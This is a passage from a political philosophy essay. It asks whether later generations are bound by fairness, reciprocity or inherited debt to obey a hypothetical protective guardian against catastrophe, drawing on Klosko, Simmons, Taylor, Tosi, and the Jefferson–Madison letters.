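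The protection becomes indispensable somewhere between 2 in 100 and 20 in 100, but Klosko's definition doesn't specify where. He calls goods that people could do without "discretionary". According to Bieber and de Jongh in *Reconfiguring Essential and Discretionary Public Goods*, philosophers cannot draw a workable line between the two kinds. A guardian's defenders could reasonably answer that 19 points is well past any sensible line, but they would have more trouble defending a rule that made people only slightly safer still.

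The alternative test is also easier to pass because the guardian removes a risk rather than a certain harm. A citizen who refuses national defence has to explain what she would do when the enemy arrived, whereas a descendant can say that she would take her chances and would probably be fine. The biologist has a good reason to take them, and makes no factual mistake in refusing, because once she counts the loss of her subject, the guardian leaves her worse off by 10 per cent of her lifetime income.

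The baker, who loses only the 4 per cent, could give the same answer, but her other choices might undermine it. Suppose she spends 1 per cent of her income on a safer car that cuts her lifetime risk of death by half a point. She is then paying nearly ten times what the guardian charges for each point of safety, so it is hard to believe that she thinks its protection isn't worth the money.

It is less clear whether Klosko would release the biologist. In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, he allows that someone may sincerely reject a good because it isn't worth the burden to her. But in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, he weighs benefits against burdens for the community as a whole. He holds that soldiers are bound to go on a mission they may not survive if the campaign is worthwhile and the army chose them fairly. The biologist could similarly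 be carrying an unusually heavy share of the burden of a scheme that is good for nearly everyone. But an army can choose soldiers by lot, while the research ban always falls on people with her interests. Arneson gives her a better defence. He accepts that forcing someone to contribute would be unjustified if the good were not worth the burden, so she would have a case if her figures were right.

A descendant might also deny that any danger exists. Klosko argues that factual beliefs do not excuse people from the obligation if almost all reputable experts reject those beliefs, and his example is denial of human-caused climate change. This rule is sensible where independent experts can check the evidence. If every estimate of the risk came from the guardian, a sceptical descendant would have much less reason to defer to it.

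### Wanting protection from someone else

Other descendants may want the safety but object to the guardian that provides it. Klosko quotes Simmons's remark that goods do not benefit people on balance if those people object strongly enough to "their costs and the manner in which they are provided". Someone who hates living under a machine's rules could be glad to be safe and still think she would be better off without the arrangement.

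Klosko's theory assumes that people cannot get these public goods without the state, and he expects anyone who disagrees to have strong arguments. A citizen can at least look for such arguments by studying how other countries provide security, but descendants under a guardian that covers the whole planet have no other arrangement to study. Requiring them to prove that human inspectors could do the job would be unfair if the guardian never let anyone try. Those who claim that only the guardian can protect people should bear more of the burden of proof.

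A similar worry applies to schemes with a long history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Normore's complaint that fairness becomes "a powerfully conservative principle" if people owe support to whichever scheme happens to exist, even though another would have benefited them more. It answers that people can have a duty to a scheme and still try to transform it, perhaps even through civil disobedience. Arneson goes further, arguing that a scheme that blocks a significantly better one is harmful and creates no obligations.

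If human inspectors could hold the risk at 2 in 100, charge 1 per cent of income and leave research alone, a typical descendant would gain 17 per cent instead of 15, and the biologist would gain 17 per cent instead of losing 10. But neither could bring in the inspectors by breaking the guardian's rules on her own, so even a much better alternative is mainly a reason to campaign for it. If the guardian prevented people from ever switching, Arneson's condition could end the duty altogether.

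### From protection to everything else

Besides protecting people, governments build roads and run parks, and Klosko's three conditions do not yet explain why anyone should pay for these. In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, he rejects the idea that many discretionary goods together make up an indispensable package, because if it is wrong to make someone pay for one thing she could do without, it is worse to make her pay for ten.

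His solution is to let a scheme that already provides presumptive goods take on other tasks. Before people owe a scheme anything, its supporters must show that it provides presumptive goods, is worth the burdens it imposes and is fair. Once they have, the burden of proof shifts to anyone who objects to paying for the parks. She must show that the parks have made the whole scheme unfair, or that her total burdens now exceed her total benefits. Showing that the parks cost her more than they are worth to her isn't enough.

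An original benefit as large as the guardian's can oblige descendants to pay for an alarming amount of waste. Suppose the guardian starts a programme of museums that costs each descendant 6 per cent of her income and is worth 2 per cent to her. The programme alone leaves her 4 per cent worse off, but the whole package is now worth 21 per cent of her income and costs 10 per cent. She is still 11 per cent ahead and, if the burdens are fair, still bound. A second programme on the same terms leaves her 7 per cent ahead, and a third leaves her 3 per cent ahead. Klosko might release her at that point, since he thinks the obligation ends when burdens come close to benefits. By then she is paying 18 per cent of her income for programmes worth 6 per cent to her. A guardian that removed more risk could waste more of her money before the obligation ended.

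Klosko judges the package as a whole partly because the burdens of one public good are usually hard to separate from those of another, as they are in a state that pays for everything out of general taxation. But a guardian could probably say exactly what each of its rules was for and what burden it imposed. The chemist could then ask about one ban without reopening the question of whether the guardian as a whole was worth having.

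Klosko's extension also requires the procedures for choosing the additional goods to be fair to all participants. If the founders fixed the rules permanently, or the guardian adds programmes on its own initiative, descendants have no part in any such procedure. Even on Klosko's terms, then, they could have a duty to follow the rules that protect them but not to support the museums.

Someone has to decide what the protective rules require. Klosko, in *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, connects this with authority, the state's right to substitute its judgement for its subjects' in various areas. If every chemist decided for herself which experiments were dangerous, some would get it wrong, and the shared restraint might fail. This is a reason to follow the guardian's judgement about danger, but not about museums, because people can disagree about museums without putting anyone at risk.

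Two other approaches might justify more. Patten argues in *Public Good Fairness* that relying on voluntary provision can be biased against people whose idea of a good life depends on collective action. For example, an opera lover needs others to help provide an opera house, while someone who loves mountain walks may need no help. Patten thinks fairness therefore sometimes gives states good reason to fund goods that not everyone values. But descendants could fund an opera house through their own governments, so this gives them little reason to obey a guardian that built one.

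Bieber and de Jongh argue that honest holdouts, who refuse to pay for a public good because they really don't want it, have less to complain about than philosophers usually assume if the same goods serve both essential and discretionary purposes. If the satellites used to look for dangerous laboratories also produce weather forecasts, a descendant who doesn't care about the weather has no separate bill to refuse. The museums are different, because the guardian could close them without making anyone less safe.

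A large benefit might justify more worrying things than expensive museums. In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, Klosko imagines a plague that threatens to kill a high percentage of the population, and that scientists could probably avert by experimenting on unwilling people. He tentatively suggests that perhaps the community should allow the experiments and individuals would be obligated to comply. This is an extreme case, but a guardian against global catastrophe handles extreme cases, and a descendant who accepted Klosko's reasoning might one day owe it far more than 4 per cent of her income.

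### Is this a natural duty in disguise?

Simmons thinks Klosko's argument no longer rests on fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling it a "disguised Natural Duty theory", based on an unstated duty to help supply essential goods locally, which people would have without doing anything to acquire it. If Simmons is right, the duty depends on people's need for protection, whether or not a descendant personally benefits.

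Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, cites similar criticisms from John Horton and Leslie Green. Horton says that when goods are this important, what matters is that everyone has them, not that people provide them fairly. Green argues that if everyone desperately needs something that only cooperation can provide, it is wrong not to help provide it. He doesn't think fairness can explain this, because fairness condemns people who jump the subway turnstiles but not those who choose to walk. Klosko answers the subway example easily, since nobody can opt out of national defence the way a passenger can choose to walk.

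He replies mainly that the critics ignore reciprocity, the requirement to make a fitting return for what one has received. Other people's burdensome efforts defend Anne but not Ben, who lives outside the protected area. If neither contributes, the defenders have a stronger complaint against Anne. A third person, Carl, receives his defence from another country and owes his contribution there. All three could help defend Anne's country, so a general duty to provide security doesn't explain why only she owes that country a contribution.

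Klosko's second argument is about how much a duty to rescue can demand. Most people condemn someone who lets a man drown to save her shoes, but usually not someone who won't enter a burning building that might collapse on him. Duties to rescue don't normally require large sacrifices, but states demand high taxes and sometimes military service. Klosko's 2025 paper supposes that Alicia must serve two years in the army, which is a lot to ask of her as an act of rescue. It is easier to justify if other people have each served two years to protect her.

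The case of the guardian weakens the first argument. Everyone on Earth is in Anne's position, and no one is in Ben's or Carl's. If a settler on Mars, beyond the guardian's reach, did not pay the 4 per cent, people on Earth would have less of a complaint against her than against a baker in Paris who did not pay. This suggests that receiving the benefit matters. But a duty of fairness and a natural duty would both bind everyone the guardian protects to the same scheme. Natural duty theories have great trouble explaining which country's institutions a person must support, and under the guardian that question would not arise.

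The case of a single breach supports Klosko more strongly. His example is Adam, who lives in a large city where people keep the air clean by driving less and fitting catalytic converters. If Adam does neither, nobody can detect the difference. It is hard to say that he has failed to provide anyone with clean air, but he looks like a typical free rider. If a descendant's only duty were to make sure that others had protection, it would be just as hard to explain what was wrong with a lone breach of the guardian's rules.

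A natural duty theorist could reply that people must provide protection together and that each must do her part. But the theorist must then explain why she must do her part when the others will be safe without it, and the obvious answer is that leaving the work to them is unfair. Klosko notes that Wellman, who bases political obligation on a duty to rescue others, also needs a principle of fair play to explain why each individual must do a share of the common task. Cullity likewise argues in *Public goods and fairness* (2008) that when free riding on a public good is wrong, it is wrong because it is unfair.

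Simmons's charge still exposes a gap in Klosko's argument. The neighbours in Nozick's example gave up days, just as the farmers gave up nights on watch. If other people's sacrifices were enough to create a duty to reciprocate, the listener would owe something too. Klosko holds that she owes nothing because she could do without the broadcasts, but reciprocity alone doesn't explain why that should matter so much.

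His work on refusal suggests an answer. We can't tell whether someone would have wanted broadcasts in exchange for a day's work, so we would be making the choice for her. Protection from massacre or plague is so important that there is very little doubt she would choose it, and she owes others something because of the sacrifices they make. Neither step relies on a hidden duty to supply other people's needs. But this answer works only if a descendant who honestly and reasonably rejects the protection on those terms is exempt, so the duty would cover most people under a shared-restraint guardian, but not everyone.

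The dispute would matter in practice if compliance collapsed and the protection failed. On Klosko's view, a descendant would no longer benefit from her neighbours' restraint, so her duty of fairness would end. If Simmons, Horton and Green are right about the underlying principle, she might still have to help restore the protection, at least if she could do so without great hardship.

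## How much could be owed, and compared with what?

Suppose a descendant owes her neighbours something under a shared-restraint guardian, either because she has accepted her safety or because Klosko is right that acceptance is unnecessary. Her debt may still be modest. Under fair play she owes a fair share of the burdens, which are much smaller than the benefits. The guardian gives the average person safety worth 19 per cent of her lifetime income but costs only 4 per cent to run. The average debt is therefore 4 per cent, plus whatever restraint the research ban requires.

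### Equal and proportional shares

So far every descendant has gained the same 19 points, but real dangers rarely affect everyone equally. Suppose a third of people live in big cities, where an engineered disease would spread fastest, a third in small towns, and a third on remote hill farms. All have the same income. Without the guardian, the lifetime risk is 31 in 100 for city dwellers, 25 for townspeople and 4 for hill farmers. The guardian cuts it to 1 in 100 for everyone, so the three groups gain 30, 24 and 3 points, which still averages 19.

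The guardian costs 4 per head, so one city dweller, one townsperson and one hill farmer must raise 12 between them. They could pay equally or in proportion to what each gains. The table again leaves out the research ban.

| | Gain in safety | Net gain if each pays 4 | Proportional share | Net gain after paying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City dweller | 30 | 26 | 6.3 | 23.7 |
| Townsperson | 24 | 20 | 5.1 | 18.9 |
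| Hill farmer | 3 | −1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Under equal shares, the hill farmer pays 4 for protection worth 3 to her. Calling her a free rider for refusing would be odd, since she would be better off with neither the guardian nor the bill. Proportional shares charge each person about 21 per cent of what their own safety is worth to them, which leaves everyone better off.

Simmons reads "fair share" this way, so he thinks someone who gets a very small share of the benefits still owes a little, provided she accepts them. The hill farmer can therefore refuse to pay 4, but she still owes 0.6, even though she gains so little.

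One awkward result is that people pay more for being in more danger. The city dweller pays ten times as much as the hill farmer, and she may live in the city only because she couldn't find work anywhere else. Taylor thinks proportional shares suit optional public goods, such as parks and museums, better than essential ones, which justice requires. A state does no injustice by having no museums, so if it builds them, it should make them equally worthwhile for everyone who pays. But many people think the state may tax healthy people for others' expensive medical treatment, even if the healthy never get a comparable return.

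Protection from catastrophe looks essential, so a rich hill farmer might have to contribute far more than 0.6. But she would owe the extra as a matter of justice, for other people's safety, and it would be misleading to tell her that she owed it in return for her own 3 points.

### Counting what people could have had instead

Taylor mainly aims to answer Nozick's complaint that fair play could tie people to a scheme when they would prefer another one, or none. He imagines that Joan and Roberta each get 10 units of benefit from public broadcasting and pay 5 units in tax. Each comes out 5 ahead, and their shares look proportional because they gain and pay the same. But Roberta could have spent her 5 units on hiking equipment and got 20 units of benefit.

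Taylor calls the tax itself the accounting cost. The economic cost also includes what a person could have gained by using her contribution differently, and Taylor thinks this cost should be proportionate to benefit. Joan and Roberta benefit equally, so they should bear equal economic costs, which means that Roberta must pay less than 5. If a scheme makes up for everyone's lost alternatives in this way, nobody in it can complain that she would have preferred something else. Taylor concludes that fair play can cover many goods that people could live without, which Klosko denies.

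The same method could help the biologist, whose forbidden subject was worth 25 per cent of her lifetime income to her. Cancelling her 4 per cent charge would not be enough, because she would still lose 25 per cent and gain 19. But if one person in a thousand is in her position, the other 999 could each pay 4.025 per cent instead of 4, which would fund a payment of about 21 per cent to her. Her burden would then be about 4 per cent, like everyone else's. Simmons is right that some burdens, such as the research ban, can't be divided unequally, but payments can sometimes even out people's total burdens.

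Finding out what people have lost is difficult. As Taylor reports, Klosko argues that tastes for inessential goods vary so much that, in practice, we would have to take each person's word for what she gains. Taylor replies that estimates need only be roughly right. Welfare economists already work out who gains and loses from government policies, and a state can exempt people without cars from a road tax. He also disregards preferences that are insincere, irrational or ill-informed.

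Rough estimates would probably be good enough for the hill farmers, whose lower risk depends on where they live. They would be much less reliable for the biologist, because only she knows how much her subject means to her. If people could receive a fifth of a lifetime's income by saying they cared deeply about studying pathogens, many would say so falsely. The guardian could limit payment to people who had trained in the subject, but that would exclude those whom the ban had stopped from training.

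Taylor's rule also seems stricter than Klosko's about the museums that cost 6 per cent of income and are worth 2 per cent. Klosko might let the guardian charge for them because the whole package still leaves people better off. On Taylor's measure, people would be better off keeping the money, so no division of the cost could make the museums acceptable to everyone. Taylor doesn't claim to have answered Nozick's point about the thrown book. He sets it aside because it counts equally against Klosko.

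### Better than nothing, or better than the alternative?

The guardian's net value is 15 when compared with no protection at all. That baseline suits the guardian's defenders, but the descendants might choose another. Suppose that national governments could enforce a treaty that cut the risk to 3 in 100 and cost 1 per cent of income. The treaty would provide 17 points of safety, for a net value of 16. Compared with the treaty, the guardian would have a net value of minus 1.

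This result depends on how much people value safety. The guardian is 2 points safer than the treaty and costs an extra 3 per cent of income, so anyone who would give up more than 1.5 per cent of her income for a point of safety should prefer the guardian. The test case uses 1 per cent, but 1.5 would not be odd, particularly since 2 points of risk among eight billion people means 160 million deaths. The guardian beats no protection for anyone who values a point at more than about 0.2 per cent. The claim that the descendants are better off than with no protection is therefore much more secure than the claim that they have the best arrangement available.

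The guardian could not close the gap by dividing its charges differently. Its average net value would still be 15, compared with the treaty's 16, so it cannot leave everyone as well off as the treaty would. Taylor's method can compensate a few people who would have done better under another scheme, but it doesn't work when people would have done better on average.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Normore complains that fair play is conservative. The complaint is about cases like this, where fairness requires the descendants to support whichever scheme came first. They owe support to the guardian if the founders chose it, but would have owed it to the treaty if the founders had chosen that instead.

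The encyclopedia's reply, that people may support a scheme and still try to transform it, seems right about what one person should do in the meantime. Her neighbours are keeping her safe by following the guardian's rules, and she can't reciprocate by following the rules of a treaty that doesn't exist. It would also be unfair for her to pay only 1 per cent on the ground that protection ought to cost no more. Her neighbours are paying 4 per cent, and they would have to make up the difference if the guardian needs the money.

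But being free to press for change may not help the descendants much, because they could campaign for centuries and still bear the 4 per cent burden. Replacing the guardian could be dangerous while the new system was taking over. If the changeover added a one-time risk of 3 points, the generation that made it would lose 3 and gain 1, leaving it 2 worse off. Each later generation would gain 1, so the change would break even only in the third generation. Every generation that considered only its own interests would therefore vote to keep the guardian, even if everyone agreed that the treaty was better.

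Normore's objection is therefore more serious for an order that is hard to replace than for an ordinary club. It shows that a descendant's duty to comply counts for little in the guardian's favour, because she could owe her neighbours compliance with a scheme that all of them would have been right to reject at the start. It does not show that she may ignore the rules now.

### Does the scheme have to be just?

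Rawls held that fair play creates obligations only if the scheme is just. Simmons finds almost no argument for this condition in Rawls's work, apart from a comparison of unjust institutions with extorted promises, which do not bind anyone. Simmons answers that an extorted promise does not bind because it was not made voluntarily, while people can voluntarily accept benefits from an unjust institution.

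Simmons tries to supply the missing argument himself, suggesting that perhaps nobody can have an obligation to support immoral ends. But he thinks fair play keeps its force even among criminals, because each has made sacrifices that benefit the others. A bank robber who runs off with the whole haul has cheated his partners, even though none of them should have been robbing the bank. In any case, the guardian's purpose is good, so the argument about immoral ends would not apply to it.

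A more promising argument is that it seems unfair to demand a full contribution from someone who has not been offered a fair share of a scheme's benefits. Simmons agrees, but he points out that this excuses only the person treated unfairly, while Rawls's condition would excuse everybody.

The equal charge of 4 per cent treats hill farmers unfairly, so on a strict reading of Rawls's condition nobody has a duty of fair play to pay it. A city dweller who was 26 per cent better off could then stop paying because the guardian was overcharging somebody else. Under Simmons's version, the hill farmer has no such duty but the city dweller still does, which is much more plausible.

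On the proportional reading, the city dweller owes more than the guardian asks. Her fair share is 6.3, so even if she follows every rule the guardian gave her, she contributes 2.3 too little. The townsperson contributes 1.1 too little, and the hill farmer 3.4 too much. Simmons remarks that it seems only fair for people whom a scheme unjustly favours to carry heavy burdens.

This might seem to mean that the more an unjust scheme favours people, the more strongly they must support it. Simmons replies that the injustice is a reason to oppose the scheme, one that can outweigh the duty of fair play. He also says that people whom a scheme treats badly can avoid any obligation by refusing its benefits.

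His second answer does not help much under a guardian. Suppose the guardian protects a minority as well as it protects everyone else but bars them from public office. They can't refuse this protection, and they may be very glad of it, so by Simmons's test they have probably accepted the benefit. They benefit slightly less than other people, so they would owe slightly less. But slightly reducing what they owe seems the wrong response to their being shut out of public life, and Rawls's condition seems more plausible here than it did in the case of the hill farmer.

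Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, describes a weaker condition that could handle both cases. He says most defenders of fair play require only that a scheme be reasonably just and its burdens reasonably fair, so small flaws leave the duty intact but serious ones end it. Overcharging hill farmers by 3.4 per cent might be tolerable, at least for the people who gain from it, but excluding a minority from office probably would not be.

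Tosi also limits which injustices count. In a school basketball game, it doesn't matter to fair play that one school is in a much richer district, but it would matter if one team had to shoot at a smaller hoop. On this view, a descendant in a poor country can't escape her duty by pointing to inequalities the guardian didn't create, though she can complain if the rules themselves put people like her at a disadvantage.

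### Contributing and obeying

A fair share could still take some form other than obedience. The philosopher Jiafeng Zhu argued in 2014 that even if people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe the others a fair return, fairness alone cannot require them to give it by following the scheme's rules. A descendant might run a forbidden experiment but pay 8 per cent of her income instead of 4, or work unpaid for two years as a safety inspector. If fairness is about restoring a just balance of benefits and burdens, she seems to have done enough.

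One answer is that she takes an extra benefit by choosing how to contribute, since her neighbours don't get to choose. But she could make up for that benefit too, perhaps by working for a third year, and Tosi concedes that the answer fails for this reason.

One critic whom Tosi mentions goes further and suggests that a rule-breaker who runs a high enough risk of punishment isn't free riding, because the risk is itself a burden. A descendant with a 1 in 10 chance of losing 40 per cent of her income has an expected loss of 4 per cent, which is what the guardian charges. But fair play surely requires a burden that helps to produce the benefit, and her risk does nothing to keep anyone safe.

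A stronger answer is that the scheme would collapse if everyone chose how to contribute. Tosi (2016), in *Playing Fair and Following the Rules*, sets out Zhu's replies. Zhu says schemes do not generally depend on people who are bound only by fairness. He also thinks the answer assumes what it has to prove, because people who repay in other ways are to blame for a collapse only if fairness already required them to follow the rules. And if the aim is to prevent collapse, it would be enough to let the scheme force people to give the support it needs, even if they did not owe it obedience.

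Zhu's first reply works for a club whose members have mostly signed up, but it is much weaker for a guardian. If hardly any descendants have agreed to the rules, a shared-restraint guardian depends almost entirely on people whom only fairness could bind to it. His last reply is more damaging, because a guardian may be entitled to stop dangerous research whether or not the researcher has a duty to obey. The need to keep everyone alive therefore does not by itself establish that duty.

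Tosi tries to avoid the problem by arguing that free riding is wrong because it is disrespectful, whether or not it harms anyone. A free rider enjoys benefits that depend on other people following the rules but refuses to follow them herself, and so claims a higher status than theirs. Following Kant, Tosi asks whether a person's policy could still achieve its purpose if everyone adopted it. If everyone took the benefits and ignored the rules, the benefits would disappear. Tosi thinks the same would happen if everyone repaid in whatever way they liked, so a descendant who offers work or money instead of obedience also wrongs her neighbours.

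This is convincing for dangerous experiments under a shared-restraint guardian. If everyone ran them and paid double, the guardian would have plenty of money, but people would still die. It is less convincing for the 4 per cent charge. If a few people preferred to work instead of paying it, and the guardian had useful work for them, the protection might continue just as well. The chemist's policy might be to run only experiments that really are safe, and everyone could adopt it without harm unless the guardian had to use scarce inspections on them. The result of Tosi's test depends on the rule and on how narrowly we describe what the person is doing.

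His later article relies more on a comparison with consent. Someone who signs a contract to paint a house can't send the owner a piano of equal value instead, and nobody thinks this is a flaw in the theory of contracts. A contract specifies what each person owes, and Tosi thinks the rules of a cooperative scheme do the same for those who accept its benefits. He develops a remark of Rawls's into the idea that the members own the benefits jointly and the rules are an open offer to share them. On this view, someone who takes the benefits and repays in her own way ignores the offer and imposes a different deal on everyone else.

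The painter, however, agreed to paint the house. Taylor notes that a person who makes a promise decides what she will owe, £10 or £20, whereas a government decides what its citizens must contribute. So a descendant can reasonably ask Zhu's question of why she must keep to terms the founders wrote, though it would be absurd for the painter to ask this about terms she accepted. The descendant also can't reject the terms and go without the safety. Tosi's comparison works best for people like Jones at the well, who could have left the water alone.

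### Rules that do no good

Some of a guardian's rules may be useless. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whose argument Tosi discusses, imagines passengers in a leaking lifeboat who choose Bob to make a plan. Bob tells everyone to bail out water, pray to Poseidon, whip themselves with belts, and pay $50 each to Sally, who helped get him elected. Huemer thinks fairness requires a passenger to bail but not to do the rest, because only bailing helps keep the boat afloat.

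Tosi disagrees. People in a crisis often have different views about what will work, and some may cooperate only if others accept measures that those others consider pointless. If nobody could be bound to follow a rule she thought useless, people could never rely on such a compromise, and the boat might sink while they argued. He says the system of rules has to be effective as a whole, even if some of the rules are not.

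Tosi's argument could explain why a descendant should keep some rules that achieve nothing by themselves. Perhaps several countries agreed to restrict pathogen research only because the others accepted a ban on some harmless kind of chemistry, and they would withdraw if people ignored that ban. A chemist who obeyed the ban would then help to hold the agreement together, even though her experiment would endanger nobody. But if those countries had stopped caring about the chemistry ban, it would be hard to say what her obedience contributed. The argument explains well why people must keep a bargain that others still rely on, but it gives much less support to rules that survive only because the founders made them impossible to repeal.

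Klosko argues that a theory based on fairness can settle exactly what people owe, and that theories based on gratitude or tacit consent have trouble doing so. He seems to be right about the ban on dangerous research. A descendant's neighbours keep her alive by not running such experiments, and she can hardly protect them in return without doing likewise. Fairness seems less exact about the guardian's running costs. Money is the obvious contribution, but two years of skilled inspection might reasonably replace it.

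According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Valentini's test for a content-independent duty is that whatever justifies the duty must be present in an order's commands even when their content varies a good deal. Fairness does badly on this test. It supports the pathogen ban strongly, but the chemistry ban only while someone depends on it. For the hill farmer, it supports 0.6 of the 4 per cent that the guardian demands.

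## Do debts to the founding generation pass to descendants?

Under fair play, a descendant would owe compliance to her living neighbours. But many people would say she owes something to the founders, who paid for the guardian and without whom she might be dead. If that debt passed to her, it could bind her even under the self-sufficient guardian, where fair play does not bind her.

The difficulty is that the founders are dead, so a descendant can't bargain with them, pay them back or ask them to release her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out that people who are never alive at the same time cannot cooperate or exchange anything directly. The classic argument about whether a descendant could owe the founders anything took place in letters between Thomas Jefferson and James Madison, who both later became presidents of the United States.

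### Jefferson on binding the next generation

In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He started from a principle he thought self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is a legal right to use property and take what it produces without owning it. Someone with the usufruct of an orchard may pick the apples but not cut down the trees.

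Jefferson argued that when a landowner dies, his land goes back to society. His children or creditors may get it, but only because society's laws give it to them, so he has no natural right to make the next holder pay his debts. If he had such a right, he could borrow against several lifetimes of harvests and spend the money himself, and the land would then belong to the dead. Jefferson thought that a whole generation has no more rights than the individuals in it. A society can make an heir pay a dead man's creditors, but no authority stands above two generations to impose a similar rule on them, so he concluded that they are like two independent nations under the law of nature.

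Jefferson imagines that Louis XV's generation borrowed from moneylenders in Genoa so that it could eat, drink and be merry. The French would pay no interest for 19 years and then 12⅝ per cent of the original loan every year for ever, which is roughly the annual interest on a 5 per cent loan after 19 years of unpaid interest has been added to it. Jefferson thinks their successors would owe the Genoese nothing.

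To work out how long a generation can bind itself, Jefferson first supposed that all its members came of age together at 21 and died together 34 years later. At 21 they could take on debts lasting 34 years, but at 54 they could commit themselves for only one. Real generations replace one another gradually, so he looked for the point at which most of the adults alive at the time of a decision would be dead. Using a table of 23,994 deaths by age, published by the French naturalist Buffon, he calculated a term of 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that no public debt, law or constitution could validly last longer, and that enforcing a law or constitution after that would be "an act of force, and not of right".

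The term would be longer today. In a stable population where everyone lived to 80, half the adults would die within about 30 years. On Jefferson's view, the guardian's rules would lapse at that point, while half the founders were still alive, and would bind later generations only if they readopted them.

Jefferson thought a power of repeal was no substitute for an expiry date, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can keep a law in force after most people have turned against it. He was anticipating the objection that the living accept any law they could repeal but don't. The problem would be far worse under an AI that periodically reloaded its original copy to correct drift, because its subjects would have no legislature to petition.

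Expiry dates would do no harm under a self-sufficient guardian, but under a shared-restraint guardian, a missed renewal would bring the old danger back. If we spread the 19 points of risk evenly over an 80-year life, one year without protection adds about a quarter of a point to each person's risk. In a population of eight billion, that means about 19 million deaths on average.

Jefferson's argument also fits the founders' protective order less well. The borrowers in his example consumed everything and left their successors the debt, whereas the founders spent their own resources on something that would keep protecting people after they died.

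### Madison's charge for improvements

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, dated 4 February 1790, Madison replied that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. He argued that the dead have improved it, and that those who benefit from the improvements inherit an obligation with them. The living can meet that obligation only by carrying out the will of the dead that accompanies the improvements.

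Few texts better support the view that descendants must obey than Madison's. In his terms, the guardian is an improvement, the descendants benefit from it, and the founders' rules closely resemble a will attached to it. His examples are also close to this case. He mentions debts for repelling a conquest, whose evils would otherwise descend through many generations, and he suggests that the debt of the United States at the time was mainly for the benefit of posterity. Nineteen years might not be long enough to pay off such debts.

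But Madison divided a society's decisions into constitutions, laws containing commitments that the legislature cannot revoke (such as public debts), and ordinary laws, and he used the argument about improvements only for the second kind. His main objections to letting constitutions and ordinary laws expire are practical. He thought a constitution that people had to keep renewing would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions and perhaps leave the country without a government between terms. If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would expire with them, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached.

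The guardian's rules would raise similar problems. In the eighteenth year of a nineteen-year ban, a laboratory owner would have good reason to start preparing for forbidden research. This is a reason not to let the ban expire automatically, but it concerns the safety of the living and doesn't show that they owe the founders anything. Madison's argument about improvements applies fairly directly to a charge for building the guardian, which resembles a public debt. The argument applies less clearly to a research ban, which is more like an ordinary law.

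Madison appealed to tacit assent to explain why ordinary laws bind people who never voted for them, and he thought we may infer it wherever nobody positively dissents. He also argued that Jefferson needed it. Jefferson let a majority of the living bind the minority, but Madison held that majorities have no natural right to do this and get the right from an agreement that everyone must originally have accepted. Without tacit assent, each person coming of age would have to accept majority rule expressly, or society would have to pass all its laws again by unanimous vote. Even if the descendants voted to keep the guardian, they would face this difficulty a year later, when people who had not voted came of age.

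Relying on tacit assent largely abandons the idea of an inherited debt, because it binds the descendants through their own silence rather than the founders' sacrifice. By Madison's own test, a chemist who has publicly rejected the rules has not assented to them.

### When would the founders be repaid?

Madison held that the living must not owe the dead more than the dead provided for them. He thought few of the burdens that nations pass down would meet even this test.

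Suppose that building the guardian cost the founders 100 units, where a unit is one per cent of a generation's lifetime income. This is far too generous to the founders, since it means they spent everything a generation earns. Suppose also that the finished guardian needs no upkeep, so all 4 units that each later generation pays count as repayment. The descendants would then repay the advance after 25 generations, or 625 years if a generation takes 25 years, and the twenty-sixth generation would owe nothing. If the guardian had cost a more believable 20 units, repayment would take five generations.

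A defender of the guardian might instead set the limit at what the descendants receive. Each generation receives safety worth 19 units and gives up 4, so after 25 generations the descendants would have received 475 units and given up 100. The total they gave up would never reach the limit, so the charge could continue for as long as the guardian did. The founders could also have set the charge at anything up to 19 units per generation.

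Madison's wording supports the limit based on cost. An advance is what one person lays out on behalf of another, and he writes of "adjusting the account" between the dead and the living. He mentions benefit to explain who must pay, not how much. The cost limit is also more reasonable. If benefit set the limit, the founders could claim the whole value of their descendants' safety, leaving the descendants no better off than if nobody had protected them. The surgeons in *Cotnam v. Wisdom* could likewise charge for their time and skill, but not for what the patient's life was worth to him.

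Interest could change the result. Public debts normally carry it, and if the founders' 100 units earned only 4 per cent per generation, about 0.16 per cent a year, the interest would use up every payment and the debt would never shrink. Adding interest makes sense if the founders borrowed the money and living bondholders are still waiting to be repaid, but those bondholders would be owed money, not obedience. If the founders gave up their own money, nobody alive has gone without it, and it is hard to see who should receive the interest.

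In the original test case, the 4 per cent pays for running the guardian, so the descendants are buying their own protection and none of the money repays the founders. A debt to the founders would be additional to the 4 per cent, and it would end once the descendants had paid it. A duty to obey the guardian's rules has no end date, so even on Madison's account it would need some other basis after the twenty-fifth generation.

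### Joining people who are already cooperating

Hume compared a generation that arrives and leaves all at once to silkworms and butterflies in *Of the Original Contract*, decades before Jefferson imagined such a generation. If one generation disappeared before the next arrived, Hume wrote, the newcomers could agree on any government they liked and ignore their ancestors' laws. But people die and are born every hour, so he thought stability requires newcomers to conform to the established constitution and keep fairly close to the path their fathers followed.

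Jefferson designed his 19-year term to allow for this overlap, but the result shows how hard it is to treat generations as separate nations. In a population of constant size, when half the original adults have died, half of the living adults came of age later. Nearly half of the adults living under a law just before it expired would therefore have had no vote on it. A woman who turned 21 a year after the vote would have to obey the law for 18 years. She has no more agreed to it than someone born a century later has, and no single day divides her nation from the old one.

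The overlap between generations also affects who has a claim on a newcomer. If human generations replaced each other all at once, as silkworms do, the first descendants would inherit a working machine and a book of rules, but nobody alive would have kept those rules for their sake. Human descendants instead grow up among people who have kept the rules for decades. Under a shared-restraint guardian, those people's restraint protected the newcomer as a child and still protects her, so they can complain if she takes advantage of them. Fair play can therefore apply to the twentieth generation without any debt passing down from the founders.

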